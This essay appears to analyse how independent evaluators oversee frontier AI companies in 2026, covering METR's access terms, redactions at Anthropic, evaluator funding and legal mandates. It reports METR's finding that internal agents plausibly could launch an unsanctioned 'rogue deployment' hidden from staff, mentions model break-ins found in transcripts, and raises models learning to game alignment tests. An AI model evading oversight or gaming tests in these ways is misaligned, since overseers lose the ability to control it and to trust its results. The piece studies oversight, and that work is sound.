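The signatories also want evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered" communication with the board, which would have helped Nathan Labenz, the GPT-4 tester whom OpenAI removed.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to guarantee with a promise alone. When companies grant access voluntarily, a company can let an evaluator's access lapse after a bad report and say that its priorities have changed. It would be very difficult for the evaluator to prove that the report was the reason.

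### AEF-1 and METR's Frontier Risk Report

The signatories want conditions like these to become standard and eventually enforceable. They cite AEF-1, a standard that sets out such terms for outside evaluations, as an example. With a shared standard, each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate terms from scratch with a much richer company. Readers can also see that an evaluation followed known terms without studying the contract.

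The letter links to work by three early adopters: a mental-health evaluation by the research organisation Transluce, SecureBio's set of principles, and METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. METR's report was a pilot for much of what followed in the autumn. It covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, with the raw reasoning, and non-public information such as how they used the models internally.

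METR's main conclusion in *Progress Report March* (2026) was that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs by itself without people in the company knowing. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing a public product, because it depends on what the agents can access inside the company and how closely staff watch them.

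METR's executive summary opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. Without such a statement, readers can't tell a complete report from one with the worst findings removed.

The right to withdraw protected the companies more than redaction did, however. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary, reports that companies could redact particular claims during a stage in April, and that any of them could have withdrawn at any time without a public note. If that is right, a company that disliked its results could have left the report without readers ever knowing it had taken part. These terms were probably necessary to persuade four competitors to join a first attempt, but a permanent system should not keep them, because the companies with the most to hide are the most likely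 to withdraw.

### Six people at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six team members desks and computers in its offices and access to internal tools. Working on Anthropic's equipment keeps sensitive material off METR's systems, which attackers probed in May.

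News reports emphasised different terms of the arrangement. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) focused on Anthropic's inability to veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes focused on its power to require redactions. Both are correct, so METR can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can remove some of the evidence for them.

METR's next publication, on 20 October, still followed the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report using only the internal version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method.

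The first results of the deeper access came on 5 November, in two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

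*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, and the difference between them explains part of this disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

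Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate. But the company had named a doubling as one of the signs it would look for, so a reader would naturally have taken the sentence to mean that the warning level was still some way off. METR corrected that impression within three months, while the question still mattered. The correction is the best result so far from any of the new arrangements, though it didn't strictly require placing an evaluator inside the company, since METR had already read unredacted reports from Anthropic earlier in the year.

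The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less satisfying to read. METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

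Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company doubled the speed of its research would greatly help a competitor, and if Amodei is right about the danger of moving too fast, publishing it would make the danger worse. The letter's signatories would also let companies protect critical intellectual property. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence about this risk, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public also has commercial reasons to keep such evidence secret.

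METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so a second opinion would be particularly useful. Anthropic could let another evaluator with relevant expertise read the same evidence under the same restrictions, and let both publish their estimates. This would show the public whether the conclusion depended on who had read the evidence, without revealing anything new to competitors.

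### What access can't provide

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asks how to make sure that the results of this access are useful. In remarks that EconoTimes quotes from TechCrunch, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models. Six evaluators each reading one transcript a minute, 40 hours a week, would need more than 600 years to read that many. Evaluators will have to take samples and use software, probably including AI models, to choose what to read. Even with complete access, an evaluator with a poor search method could miss the same incident that the company missed.

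Embedding addresses part of this problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists things an embedded evaluator can do that an outside tester can't, such as following the decisions about how to build a model and talking directly to the people who make those decisions. A ten-minute conversation with an engineer may reveal which of the 481 million transcripts are worth reading. But nobody else can repeat that kind of evidence, so it works better for finding problems than for proving there are none.

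Cotra's (2026) deeper objection, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI, because the science is so young. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers evaluators' work valuable but argues that the evidence itself should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on private judgement.

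A financial auditor can give a one-page opinion because accountants largely agree on what counts as profit. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI company's research has doubled in speed, as METR's uncertainty in November showed. Anthropic replies that some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so without private access nobody outside would see it. That argument answers a demand to publish everything, but not a demand to publish the methods and as much of the data as possible. A company could have someone else check that its redactions go no further than necessary.

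Three days after Amodei's essay, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect most people, or protect companies more than the public. The centre, a civil liberties group, cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

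This warning fits Anthropic's work so far. METR's two documents in November concerned the automation of AI research. The company may have good reason to start there, but that assessment does not protect a job applicant whom a model treats unfairly or a lonely teenager who relies on one for advice. The letter's signatories ask for several organisations to cover different risks, and warn that embedded evaluation should add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

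### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, on the same day as the open letter. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for this work. (Constantin described the figure as a payment from Anthropic to Accenture, which is not quite what the company wrote.)

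The obvious objection is the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said that pooled or government money would be better.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Constantin notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. A consulting firm that has built part of its business on a supplier's model has reasons not to embarrass the supplier. The open letter's first condition rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company, so Accenture seems to fail it.

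Accenture would also seem not to meet a requirement that Anthropic has proposed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a legislative proposal that would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic also suggested rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer could not choose the most lenient one.

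In Anthropic's defence, neither a common fund nor a government scheme existed in September, and waiting for one could have taken years. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. But financial auditors work under professional standards and legal liability that AI evaluators mostly don't have. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assessors need similar rules on competence, conflicts of interest and quality control. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from the rules, though this doesn't make them a bad idea.

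METR relies on donations, which avoids most of this difficulty and for now makes it the more credible of the two. Donations would be hard to extend to evaluations of every developer, because donors may tire of paying to inspect some of the richest companies in the world. METR also still depends on those companies for access and free use of their models. A better arrangement would have every large developer pay into a common fund in proportion to its spending on training, and let the fund choose the evaluators, so that an evaluator would lose nothing by writing an unwelcome report.

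### From promise to legal duty

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft did not sign, despite Nadella's support for embedding outside evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering making it binding.

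It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

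Requiring an auditor is also weaker than requiring an embedded evaluator. Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who may do the assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, ask it to examine a small part of them, and truthfully say that the company had met the deadline.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test those models adversarially, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It does not require outsiders to do the testing. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. Since August 2026, the European Commission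 has been able to fine companies that break Article 55.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an outside audit every year.

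In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American law require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on this point but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

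Karpf objected to the September essay on the grounds that the company winning the race should not decide how the industry is policed. A law would largely meet this objection, particularly if evaluators could report to a regulator with the power to delay a release. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR's strongest possible response is to tell the public.
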